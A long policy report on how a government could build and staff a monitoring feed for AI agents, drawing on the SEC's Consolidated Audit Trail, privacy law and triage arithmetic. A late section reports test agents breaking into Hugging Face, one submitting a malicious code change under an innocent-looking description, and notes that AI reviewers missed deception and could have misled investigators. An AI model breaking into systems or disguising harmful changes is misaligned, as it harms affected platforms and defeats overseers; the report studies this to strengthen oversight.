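Congress often passes budgets late and funds agencies at the previous year's level in the meantime. Flat funding is a poor fit for a database whose volume depends on trading. If the CAT's costs rose by 8.5% a year, as they did from 2021 to 2024, three years of flat funding would leave the SEC more than a fifth short of what it needed. Costs have fallen since, so flat funding might be enough for a while, but nobody can be sure of that three years ahead.

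The CFTC's history is a warning about underfunding. The agency asked for $315 million for 2014, when it was still struggling to make sense of its swap reports, and received $215 million. More money might not have fixed badly designed rules, but it would have paid for more programmers and analysts.

Government shutdowns could also interrupt data collection. During the 43-day shutdown in October and November 2025, the SEC sent most of its staff home, but the CAT had its own funding and could keep collecting data. Under the new proposal, the CAT would need funds that the SEC had already committed, or legal permission to continue without them, to keep collecting during a shutdown. A gap would do lasting damage because firms would later have to resend the missing days' data, and the links in the database would have to be rebuilt.

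Congress could protect the system by approving money for several years at a time or letting the SEC carry unspent funds forward. The UK's FCA avoids the problem because it funds itself through fees on the firms it regulates. The fees give it steadier funding but less outside pressure to limit spending, since the firms can't refuse to pay.

### Possible owners for an AI feed

Based on experience with the CAT, there seem to be four broad options for an AI monitoring feed. The ratings in the table are judgments, and a well-designed version of any option could do better than its rating.

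| Owner | Speed | Expertise | Independence from AI companies | Exposure to lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Slow unless it buys an existing system | Strong in law, weaker in AI | High | High at first, over its legal powers |
| Industry body | Slow if members must agree | High | Low if members control votes and money | High, over fees and delegated powers |
| Licensed third party | Fast once the format is settled | High in data handling, less certain in AI | Moderate, depending on who chooses and pays it | Moderate, mostly over contracts and errors |
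| Companies under inspection | Fastest | Highest | Lowest | Low until officials demand records |

An agency can move quickly when it buys something that already works. The SEC began using MIDAS, a data system built by Tradeworx, in January 2013, six months after it adopted the CAT rule. MIDAS took in about a billion records a day from data feeds that exchanges already sold to traders. The feeds had documented formats, and paying customers complained when the data was wrong. MIDAS did not show who had placed each order, which was much of the reason for building the CAT. For AI, a comparable shortcut would be to collect monthly totals or a few events that companies already log for billing.

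Agencies find it harder to match AI companies' expertise, partly because they can't pay as much. The UK's AI Security Institute has nevertheless hired researchers from leading AI companies, so a small expert team seems achievable. Running a large database takes different skills, and an agency can hire a contractor for that.

An industry body would start with people who understand the systems. But the CAT's voting rules would be even more awkward for AI, where three or four companies could account for most of the activity. If each had a vote, two of them could block a reporting field that made their products look bad. The legal position of such bodies is also uncertain. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought it likely that a private body could not exercise that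 much power without government review. An AI body with similar authority over its members would probably face the same challenge, so it would need a regulator with the power to overrule it.

Europe's trade repositories are the closest financial example of licensed third parties. They can specialize in handling data, and a regulator can withdraw their license. But they can still fail to give regulators access to the data, which is what regulators need most. In 2016 ESMA fined DTCC's European repository €64,000 because regulators could not get data promptly in 2014. Delays had grown from two days to 62. Competing repositories can also leave officials with incompatible databases, so an AI authority would do better to license one repository at a time and reopen the contract every few years.

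Leaving the records with the companies is the quickest choice and the cheapest for the government. It works tolerably well for brokers' trading records. But officials can't ask about something only the company can see, and companies can overlook faults in their own records for years, as UBS and Goldman did. If a company controls both the log and the search, the government needs a way to check what it receives, such as test accounts.

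The best arrangement is probably for an agency to choose the fields and own the data it receives, a contractor to run the database, and companies to keep the full text and produce it on request. This resembles the SEC's proposal, especially if FINRA's subsidiary stays on as operator. The main advantage of this arrangement is that one organization would have to weigh each requirement's usefulness against its cost.

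### Paying for an AI feed

A levy on AI companies would avoid some of the risks of yearly budgets, but the way a government calculates it could affect what companies record. If the government charges for each event reported, a company that logs every handover in a ticket purchase would pay several times as much as one that logs only the final payment, so it would have a reason to record less. A levy based on revenue from AI services would avoid this problem, but it would not discourage padded logs, so the agency would have to exclude duplicate text through the reporting format.

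With so few payers, one lawsuit could also hold up a large share of the money, such as 20% if five companies split the bill equally. A levy set by statute would be safer than one set by agency order, though it would not prevent every lawsuit. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the CAT's funding order for poor reasoning, and a statute is much less vulnerable to that objection because a company would have to challenge Congress's decision instead of an agency's explanation of its formula.

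The levy would also need a ceiling. Without one, the agency could keep adding requirements and charging companies for them, much as the SEC did with the CAT. If Congress fixed the total for three years, the agency would have to choose between keeping old records longer and adding a new search. A sudden rise in AI use could still exhaust the budget, so the agency should be allowed to sample records or keep them for less time when volume passes a set level.

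### When the product changes before the database is ready

If a government had adopted a reporting rule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and taken as long as the CAT took, it would finish in late 2034. The rule would probably have had fields for the user's message and the chatbot's reply, but none for a payment, a request for approval or a task that one agent hands to another. The exchanges could take twelve years to complete the CAT because a stock order in 2024 still had a symbol, a price and a quantity.

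An AI project could skip 53 of the CAT's 144 months if the agency wrote the plan itself and chose a competent contractor the first time, but that would still leave more than seven and a half years. FINRA's 16 months from appointment to the first broker reports is a more hopeful precedent. However, FINRA started from a two-decade-old reporting system, which an AI contractor would not have, and the 16 months don't include writing or approving a rule.

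Putting the details in a manual would help, because the agency could revise it without rewriting the rule. The CAT's manual changed roughly every three or four months while the system was running. AI companies could probably manage a similar pace if the changes were small. But frequent revisions force companies to keep adapting their software, and analysts may no longer be able to compare one year with the next.

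Fields that record what software did, such as spending a person's money, sending a message for them or deleting their files, should last longer than fields that depend on how the model works. A field for a model's written reasoning, for example, would become useless if future models stopped producing it in readable form. A field for payments would have been almost empty in 2022 but would now record the $780 ticket to Lisbon.

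## Privacy and security limits on what a government can hold

The 2016 plan for the CAT required brokers to report each customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number, so that a regulator who saw a suspicious order could quickly find out who had placed it. The SEC has since dropped these requirements, although the CAT still uses a code to link each order to a customer. Replacing names with codes would protect AI users much less than it protects investors, because people often reveal who they are in the text of a conversation.

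### How the CAT lost its customer records

The SEC removed the personal data in three steps.

| Date | What brokers no longer had to report | What the CAT still collected |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Social security and other taxpayer numbers, full birth dates, account numbers | Names, addresses, birth years and a coded identifier |
| February 2025 | Names, addresses and birth years of people with a US taxpayer number | The same details for foreigners, and the names and addresses of companies |
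| January 2026 | The remaining names, addresses and birth years, and companies' tax numbers | Coded identifiers |

In 2025 the SEC explained that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could still get a name from the broker. The 2026 order addressed some less obvious ways that personal details could get into company records. These records often contained the names and birth dates of the people behind the company, and a broker could mistakenly enter a person's social security number as the company's tax number, since both have nine digits. The order requires the CAT's operator to delete the customer details it had already collected. In April the exchanges were still carrying out the changes.

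FINRA supported the removal and said effective oversight did not require collecting every customer's name in advance. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the 2025 decision a mistake. It argued that the SEC would take longer to identify manipulators, and that hackers could already steal the same details from banks and brokers. The second argument is fairly weak, since hackers would have to break into many brokers to get what the CAT held in one place.

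### A code in place of a name

The CAT still has to recognize a customer who trades through several brokers. It uses a code called the CAT Customer ID, or CCID, which takes two transformations to create.

The broker runs the customer's social security number through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters and is normally very hard to reverse. The broker sends the string, but not the number, to an isolated part of the CAT. Software there transforms the string again to produce the CCID, which the broker never sees. Another database matches the CCID to the code that identifies the broker's account in the order records.

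Suppose a trader has an account that Broker 1 calls F118 and another that Broker 2 calls G907. Both brokers start from the same social security number, so the CAT gives both accounts the same CCID, say C5521. If F118 places large buy orders and cancels them just after G907 sells, an analyst who searches for C5521 can see a possible case of spoofing that neither broker could see alone. The method works less well for foreigners, who may give different brokers different identity documents and end up with several CCIDs.

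The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, objected that the first transformation is easy to reverse. Only a billion social security numbers are possible, so a thief who stole the strings could hash every number and find the matches in seconds on a modern graphics card. The exchanges replied that the CAT has to keep the strings, or it would give a returning customer a new CCID each time. They added that very few staff can enter the isolated database. Their reply justifies storing something, but not something a thief could reverse. In principle, the CAT could combine each string with a secret key and store only the result, which would still let it recognize returning customers.

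### What investigators now request from brokers

To find out who C5521 is, a regulator looks up the linked accounts and asks the two brokers who owns them. The New York Stock Exchange and its sister exchanges told the SEC that exchanges have gone back to using blue sheets for this since the 2025 exemption.

A blue sheet gives the customer's name, address, taxpayer number and employer, along with the trade. Brokers have ten business days to respond to a request for one. According to the SEC, blue sheets cover only completed trades, so they can't show the cancelled orders in a spoofing case. They also have no field for the CCID or the CAT's account codes, which makes it hard to match a blue sheet to the right order.

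Blue sheet requests can also cover many people, because the SEC may ask for every account that traded a certain stock over a certain period. The Financial Information Forum warned that one response could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers. Removing names from the CAT could therefore send more personal data through an older and less secure system. Brokers want to replace that system with one in which a regulator submits a list of account codes and receives only those customers' details. In March 2026 FINRA was still considering how to build the replacement.

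Companies may be harder to identify than people. The CAT keeps legal entity identifiers, but fewer than 1% of the 4.2 million US companies and other organizations in its records had one.

In Europe, by contrast, transaction reports under MiFIR still include an individual customer's name, date of birth and a national identifier, so trade surveillance can evidently operate under either policy.

### Leaks from inside the SEC

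In July 2026 the SEC's inspector general reported on a leak from another SEC database, the enforcement division's case management system. *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (Randall, 2026) describes how a now-retired employee opened the file on a live investigation at home without authorization. She wanted to show her adult son that the agency was pursuing the matter, and she left the room while he looked at the screen. He posted a screenshot on X in May 2025 and sent other images in private messages, including one with the contact details of an SEC employee on the case. The inspector general also found that she had opened the file on a related investigation without permission. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges.

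The ASA cited the leak as a reason to abolish the CCID, noting that the CAT must support at least 3,000 users at once. But a screenshot of CAT order records would show CCID codes instead of names, so the leak is better evidence for removing names than for removing the codes too.

Training and warnings don't always stop insiders from mishandling data. In a separate case, the SEC Office of Inspector General found that an enforcement attorney had sent more than 500 emails containing nonpublic information to and from a personal account over four years. Some of the emails identified whistleblowers. The attorney had taken more than a dozen training courses, and the agency had counseled him at least five times. In 2016, hackers also broke into EDGAR, the SEC's system for company filings, and stole unpublished earnings reports that traders then used. An authority that collects AI conversations should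 plan for some of them to leak.

### The case against the CAT

In April 2024 investors sued the SEC over the CAT in a federal court in Texas, in a case now called *Davidson v. Atkins*. Their lawyers are from the New Civil Liberties Alliance, a legal group that challenges the powers of government agencies. In an episode of the group's podcast, *Unwritten Law* (2026), the lawyers describe the CAT as dragnet surveillance of people who are not suspected of wrongdoing. They argue that it violates the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Fifth, and that Congress neither clearly authorized it nor funded it.

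The court has not reached those questions. In June 2025 the SEC asked it to pause the case because changes to the CAT might make the dispute moot, according to Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al*. In February 2026 the court extended the pause until July 15. A search in early December found no later ruling, though court records may contain one. If Congress funds the CAT, as the SEC now proposes, the complaint about money would lose much of its force, but the complaint about surveillance would become stronger because the government would own the database.

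Removing names has not satisfied all the critics. SIFMA points out that once a regulator knows who a CCID belongs to, it can follow that person's trades indefinitely, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. In its April 2026 review, the SEC asked how to stop an official from using the CAT to target someone out of personal or political hostility.

Regulators reply that they can't detect manipulation across brokers without a way to recognize the same customer. The New York Stock Exchange says its exchanges need CCIDs to do their job, and that without them they would have to send brokers more burdensome requests. One critic, the consulting firm Data Boiler, suggested letting officials search the CAT only after other data shows signs of irregular trading. This would protect ordinary investors, but it would miss schemes that look normal until an analyst notices that one customer controls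 both accounts. A better safeguard would let analysts search the codes but require them to document a reason and get approval from someone outside the investigation before they obtain a name.

### Why codes protect conversations less well

A trading record may show that someone bought 100 shares of a drug company, while a conversation with a chatbot may reveal that the user is pregnant, wants to leave her husband, has a visa problem or dislikes the president. Replacing her name with a code would not remove these details, which might be enough to identify her.

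In 2006, AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users after replacing their names with numbers. Reporters at *The New York Times* soon identified user 4417749 as a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, partly from her searches for local landscapers and for people with her surname.

A CCID for AI users would also be difficult to create. Brokers already have their customers' social security numbers, but many chatbots require only an email address, and one person may have several. To recognize the same person at two companies, a government would probably have to make AI companies check identities, which would create more personal data. Regulators can often oversee agents without identifying users this way. For example, to find out whether an agent that books travel overspends, an analyst needs codes for the agent and the task but not for the traveler.

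### Limits in American law

The Fourth Amendment has traditionally given little protection to information that people share with a company. The Supreme Court applied this "third-party doctrine" to bank records in 1976, and the doctrine is probably the biggest obstacle for the *Davidson* plaintiffs.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. Police had obtained Google's location records for phones near a robbed credit union. The justices held, six to three, that obtaining the records was a search, even though Google held them and they covered only about two hours. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) explains that the majority compared the records to emails, documents and photographs that users store with a company but still reasonably regard as their own.

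A conversation with a chatbot is much more like an email than a bank record. The ruling covers only location data. But if courts extend it to chatbots, a small random sample could need the same legal justification as a full feed, because the Court refused to make protection depend on the amount of data. The Court did not decide when such a search is reasonable. In August a federal court in Mississippi relied partly on *Chatrie* when it ruled against "tower dumps", in which police obtain records of the phones that connected to a cell tower (Arnold & Porter (2026)).

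Other rulings are more favorable to the government. In January, before *Chatrie*, a judge upheld the license plate cameras in Norfolk, Virginia, because they did not reveal people's full movements, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Finds Norfolk’s License Plate Cameras Are Constitutional* (2026). In February a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to share data with the authorities.

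Companies have Fourth Amendment rights in their own records too. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor hand over data about their hosts every month, because the judge thought it probably violated those rights. The ruling may be the closest American precedent for a monitoring feed, although in 1974 the Supreme Court allowed the government to require banks to report large cash transactions.

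Two statutes add limits. The Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a warrant for the contents of stored messages, and it stops many companies from volunteering them to the government except in cases such as emergencies. Courts have not settled whether it covers chatbots. The Privacy Act restricts federal agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, which include political speech. It makes exceptions for law enforcement and for records that a statute expressly authorizes. Congress could therefore permit a telemetry feed, but the Fourth Amendment would still apply.

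### Limits in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires authorities to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. It has stricter rules for information about health, political opinions, religion and sex life, all of which come up in conversations with chatbots.

The EU's Court of Justice has also restricted bulk access. In 2020 it ruled against a British law under which phone and internet companies sent intelligence agencies bulk records of who had contacted whom, but not what they said. In an earlier case, the court found that general access to the content of communications violates the essence of the right to privacy. A feed of full AI conversations would therefore be very hard to defend.

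Bulk collection of narrower records is sometimes lawful. In 2022 the court let governments continue to collect airline passenger data to look for terrorists and serious criminals, but it limited how long they could keep data on passengers who raised no suspicion. Bulk collection of payment records from AI agents might pass a similar test. The EU's AI Act lets authorities who give reasons request logs from providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it does not set up bulk collection.

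### Clio: summaries in place of conversations

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups answers with similar numbers.
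3. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. A model arranges the groups under broader headings, so that "finding cheap flights" might appear under "travel planning".

Staff then see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. But its privacy protection depends on the models following their instructions and has no mathematical guarantee.

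Clio can also reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. It helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search engine spam, although each conversation looked acceptable by itself. To act on such a finding, staff need to trace the group to particular accounts. A government that received only the summaries could not do this.

An investigator would lose most of the evidence about the $780 ticket to Lisbon. If the questions in step 1 asked about spending limits, Clio might report a group of 3,000 purchases that went over budget, but not what this traveler had asked for or which box the agent ticked. Rare dangers are an even bigger problem, because the minimum group size that protects privacy could also hide ten conversations a day about planning an attack.

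### Sending the question to the company

The government could also leave the records with the company and send it questions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this with medical data. In its Sentinel system, insurers and health care organizations keep their patients' records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to know whether a drug might be causing strokes, it sends them a program. Each organization runs the program on its own computers and usually returns only totals.

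An AI authority could use the same method to ask how many purchases by agents of each model version exceeded the user's limit in May. A reviewer outside the investigation would approve the question, and each company would run the same program. Software would withhold very small totals and record who asked each question.

Withholding small totals is not enough to protect privacy. An official could ask how many users in a town had discussed abortion, then repeat the question with one account left out. If the answers were 85 and 84, the official would know this user had discussed it. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each answer. It ensures that including or excluding one person changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε gives more privacy. When ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1. With the usual method for counting users,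 the answers would then be off by about 10 on average, which is enough to hide one person but hardly matters in a total of several thousand. Repeated questions weaken the protection because the noise averages out, so the system must also limit the number of questions.

If a total looked alarming, investigators could seek a warrant or other legal order for particular records. The CAT now works partly this way, since regulators search coded orders and ask brokers for the names.

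The main drawback is that investigations would take longer when a task crosses several companies. In the three-company version of the Lisbon booking, investigators would have to get the handover ID from the travel company before asking the booking company for its record, then repeat the process with the payment company. If each company took ten business days, as brokers may for a blue sheet, the inquiry would take six weeks. Any company that deleted its logs after 72 hours would have nothing left to search, so the law would also have to set a minimum retention period.

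| What the investigator wants | Clio-style summaries | Questions sent to the company |
|---|---|---|
| The frequency of a common fault | Yes, if the model looked for it | Yes, if the logs record it |
| An answer to a new question about last month | Only if the company kept the conversations | Yes, if the company kept the records |
| A very rare case | Usually no | Yes, with legal permission to see it |
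| One task across three companies | No | Yes, but slowly |
| Evidence against the company itself | Weak, because the company runs the models | Better, but the company could leave out records |

Sending questions to the company also reveals what officials suspect. Secure hardware can hide a program's contents even from the computer's owner, so it could keep the question secret. But the company would still choose which records to load, so officials would need test accounts or signed logs to check that none were missing.

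## How many analysts the data needs

An authority that receives AI records, or gains the right to search them, still needs people to interpret them. Financial regulators manage with few analysts relative to the amount of data because software filters out nearly all of it before anyone looks. The number of analysts needed depends less on the number of records than on how many alerts the software raises and how long each one takes to check.

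### From 716 billion events a day to 1,369 referrals a year

Market surveillance filters the day's events in stages. Computers run programs called "patterns" on the events, each of which looks for one kind of misconduct, such as spoofing. When trading fits a pattern, the program raises an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or starts an investigation, which may lead FINRA to bring a disciplinary case against a broker. FINRA refers matters outside its jurisdiction to the SEC or another agency, as FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, explains in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI*.

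| Stage | FINRA's published figure |
|---|---|
| Events | 716 billion a day in 2024 |
| Patterns | More than 172 in 2018 |
| Alerts | None found |
| Human reviews | None found |
| Referrals to other authorities | 1,369 in 2024 |
| Formal disciplinary cases | 730 in 2024, from all sources and not only trading data |

The 2024 figures come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and the number of patterns comes from ThinkAdvisor's *AI Will Transform Surveillance Programs Eventually* (2019). FINRA's daily count is higher than the CAT's average of 611 billion, presumably because it also covers bonds. FINRA's count adds up to about 180 trillion events for 2024, with one referral for every 130 billion events.

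Someone planning an AI feed would most want the two figures missing from the table, because alerts and reviews take up the analysts' time. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a disciplinary case that gives some idea of the workload at a single broker. The firm's software produced more than 10,000 alerts that nobody reviewed, and at times the firm had one employee on the job. If each alert took ten minutes, that employee would have needed about 208 working days to review 10,000 of them.

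The published figures show that a regulator can take in much more data without hiring in proportion. FINRA's daily events more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, while its budgeted headcount grew 16%. Referrals fell over the same period, from 1,651 to 1,369. Better patterns may have weeded out weak cases, traders may have behaved better, or analysts may have missed more, but the totals aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

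### The people behind the patterns

In the interview *Deep Learning* (FINRA, 2022), two FINRA managers explain how they rebuilt the patterns FINRA uses to detect market manipulation. C.K. Chow led a team of ten data scientists, and Susan Tibbs ran the group that investigates manipulation. Together they turned 11 rule-based patterns into eight deep-learning models, which learn from examples of good and bad trading. The work took more than a year and also involved auditors, software testers and lawyers.

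Analysts still reviewed everything the models flagged, and their decisions supplied new examples for retraining the models. Tibbs did not expect FINRA ever to automate that retraining.

Chow described two difficulties that an AI authority would also face. The models need many examples of misconduct, and for some kinds of manipulation FINRA had few, so the data scientists had to search for more or construct them. Trained models are also harder to test than rules. If a rule requires an order to exceed 10,000 shares, a programmer can check that the code uses the same threshold. A trained model has no such rule to check, so FINRA has to keep measuring how well it works.

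A single case can call for several kinds of expertise. Take customer C5521, the trader from the previous section whose two accounts seemed to be working together. A data engineer would check that the cancelled orders were real and not the result of a broken link in the CAT. A statistician would estimate how often innocent customers trade this way by chance. A former trader might recognize the orders as a hedge, a trade that offsets the risk of another. If no innocent explanation fits, a lawyer has to decide whether the evidence could prove an intent to deceive. FINRA's *Using Data to Stay Ahead of Risk* describes an intelligence team with a similar mix of data analysts, data scientists and engineers.

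An AI authority would need most of the same people, with engineers who have built agents in place of the former traders. Trading surveillance requires knowledge of one industry, but people ask chatbots about almost any subject, so the authority would also need subject specialists. A biologist can tell whether a question about a virus looks like homework, and a security engineer can tell whether an agent was testing a login or breaking into it.

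### Smaller staffs since 2025

American financial regulators have all lost staff since the start of 2025.

| Regulator | Before | After | Change | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | 4,382 (2025 budget) | 3,812 (2026 budget) | −13% | $1.22 billion (2026) |
| SEC | About 5,000 (2024) | About 4,200 (May 2025) | −16% | About $2.1 billion |
| CFTC | About 710 (2024) | About 560 (late 2025) | −21% | $365 million (2025) |

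The FINRA figures come from its April budget summary (FINRA 2026) and exclude contractors. The SEC's chairman gave Congress the lower SEC figure, and the CFTC figures come from its inspector general. The SEC and CFTC may have hired or lost staff since.

Most of these employees don't look for market abuse. FINRA's staff also license brokers, inspect firms and run an arbitration service. At the SEC, the Analysis and Detection Center, part of the enforcement division's Market Abuse Unit, does much of the specialist work. Its analysts search trading records for people who repeatedly buy just before good news. The agency-wide totals don't show how many of these analysts left.

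Technology, including the pay of technology staff, takes up about $367 million, or 30%, of FINRA's operating budget. Updating the surveillance patterns and the tools for reviewing their results is a small part of technology spending. It cost $7.1 million in 2025, and advanced analytics and generative AI cost another $6.4 million, according to FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*.

FINRA did not cut its staff for lack of money, since it expects to add $165 million to its reserves in 2026. It offered employees a voluntary buyout, and FINRA (2026) gives the separation pay as a reason for higher costs in 2025. It says technology will make the remaining staff more efficient. Cook wrote in October 2025 that generative AI tools would save "many thousands of hours" a year. But 570 jobs are about a million working hours a year, so those savings would offset only a small part of the cut. The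 tools have improved since then, and FINRA may now expect more from them.

Average daily US stock trades rose more than 38% in 2025, to a record of about 112 million, according to a letter to the SEC from FINRA's corporate secretary, Asquith (2026). Asquith argues that the CAT saves some work because FINRA's examiners now request less data from brokers. Even so, each analyst has more trading to cover than two years ago.

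### A staffing formula

The number of people needed to review flags is a matter of simple arithmetic:

*people = (records per day × share flagged × minutes per review) ÷ minutes each person works per day*

The earlier cost estimate used 10 billion AI interactions a day, which would be a billion conversations if the average conversation had ten exchanges. A monitor that flags one conversation in 10,000 would produce 100,000 flags a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take a million minutes. An analyst works 480 minutes in an eight-hour day, so the authority would need about 2,080 analysts.

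Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for reviewing a simple case. For the $780 ticket to Lisbon, the reviewer would read the traveler's request, find the $700 limit and the ticked box, check whether the traveler had approved the higher price in a later message, and record a decision. Checking three days of an agent's work could take far longer.

The estimate of 2,080 is also too low because people use chatbots every day, and analysts don't work every day. If each analyst works 220 days a year and spends six hours a day on reviews, the authority needs about 4,600 people, more than FINRA's entire staff. At $150,000 per person a year for pay, benefits and office costs, they would cost $690 million a year, over four times the CAT's 2026 budget.

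Every term in the formula has a proportional effect, so flagging one conversation in 100,000 would cut the staff by nine-tenths. An authority short of money would be tempted to do this, but whether it should depends on how many of the dropped flags are real cases.

### Why almost every flag would be a false alarm

Suppose 100 of the billion conversations each day are cases the authority wants to find, such as an agent helping to plan an attack. Suppose also that the monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations.

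| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | About 100,000 | About 999.9 million |

Of the monitor's 100,090 flags, 90 are real cases, so its precision (the share of flags that are real) is about 0.09%. When something is very rare, even a small error rate among everything else produces far more false alarms than real cases, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

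This monitor correctly clears 99.99% of harmless conversations, which is excellent by most standards, but an analyst who reviewed 48 flags a day would still see a real case only about once every 23 working days. After three weeks of false alarms, some analysts would start to skim and miss real cases, which the formula doesn't account for.

Catching more of the real cases would hardly help. If the monitor found all 100, it would still raise about 1,000 false alarms for each one. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to around one in 11 million.

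The problem is much less severe for common faults. If agents exceeded their instructions in one conversation in 100,000, there would be 10,000 real cases a day, and the same monitor would find 9,000 of them. About one flag in 12 would be real. The authority could also review only a sample of these flags.

### Giving the first review to AI

The obvious remedy is triage, in which a second, more capable model reads each flagged conversation and passes on only the suspicious ones. At 10,000 tokens per conversation and $3 per million tokens, reading 100,000 flags a day would cost about $3,000, far less than the salaries it would save.

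The table assumes that the second model correctly passes on 90% of the real cases it reads. The number of analysts needed depends heavily on how many false alarms it dismisses.

| | No triage | Dismisses 90% of false alarms | Dismisses 99% of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags for people to review, per day | About 100,000 | About 10,000 | About 1,080 |
| People on eight-hour days | About 2,080 | About 210 | About 23 |
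| Share of those flags that are real | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 124 | 1 in 13 |
| Real cases that reach a person, of 100 | 90 | 81 | 81 |

Triage can make an impossible staffing problem manageable, but it also raises the number of missed cases from 10 to 19 a day. An authority could reduce that number by setting the second model to dismiss less, though it would then need more analysts.

The result in the last column may be optimistic. A conversation that the first monitor misclassified is likely to be confusing in some way, and the second model may misclassify it for the same reason. Both could easily flag a novelist's request for a convincing poisoning scene, for example, and send it to an analyst. Using models from different companies should reduce shared mistakes, though companies train their models on much of the same text.

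It would also be hard to find out what triage misses. In the best case above, the model dismisses about 99,000 flags a day, including nine real cases. Ten people rechecking a random 500 of these each day would find a real case roughly once every three weeks. It would be more practical to plant invented cases among the flags. If the model dismisses 20 of 200 planted cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is around 10%. But this test can't measure the miss rate for forms of misconduct that the staff didn't think to invent.

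### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

One investigation shows what it takes to analyze the logs of a serious incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the records: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their methods in unusual detail.

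| | METR's investigation |
|---|---|
| Period covered | Mostly one week |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a shared message board |
| People | Three, who also questioned nine OpenAI researchers |
| Time on site | Six days, over three visits |
| Computing | About $400,000 of AI use, which OpenAI provided free |

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours for each one. Three people working full time would take about 25 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. Computing cost an average of about $300 per transcript, although part of that was spent on the message board.

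The SEC took nearly five months to reconstruct the flash crash. METR's team reached its first conclusions within days, but with less certainty. Wijk and colleagues write that a similar study without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

The team acknowledges that AI reviewers introduced errors. One agent left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings.

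Wijk and colleagues also found a subtler fault: the reviewing model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with an innocent-looking description, and the reviewer's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh. An authority that used AI for triage would face the same risk, because a model that adopts the agent's point of view will tend to dismiss the flag it is reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, running about 5% of the agents involved, so the investigators could not rule out that it misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific sign of this.

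Access shaped the findings as much as staffing did. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on seven questions with the team in advance. The investigators could ask for data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from the published report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

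On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI chose by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set for the third visit. To test whether this set was complete, they picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Like the comparison of two banks' reports, this check required a separate record, in this case the message board.

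Readers on the forum LessWrong praised *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* but called its team too small and its scope too narrow. Several objected to using a model from the incident to judge the incident. One argued that the report could not count as truly independent because continued access depended on OpenAI's goodwill. A government with legal powers would depend less on a company's goodwill and could choose its own reviewing model, but it would still need people who can tell when that model is wrong.

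Another reader was concerned about everyday monitoring, where an employee who handles alerts from hundreds or thousands of agents will usually see a summary written by a model. That summary may itself draw on other models' summaries. If the first one leaves out an agent's deception, the employee has no reason to open the transcript. An authority could reduce this risk by requiring each summary to quote the actions that set off the alert.

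### Staff and pay at AI agencies

*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, a position paper by Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), argued that governments were writing AI rules without enough technical experts to carry them out. The bodies governments have set up since then are still small.

| Body | Staff | Public money | Technical pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, plus others | £360 million in total backing | £65,000–£145,000 |
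| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No reliable figure | About $10 million for 2026 | Federal scales, which generally stop a little below $200,000 |
| EU AI Office | Over 125 in 2025, including lawyers and policy staff | Part of the European Commission's budget | From about €4,000 a month for contract posts in 2024 |

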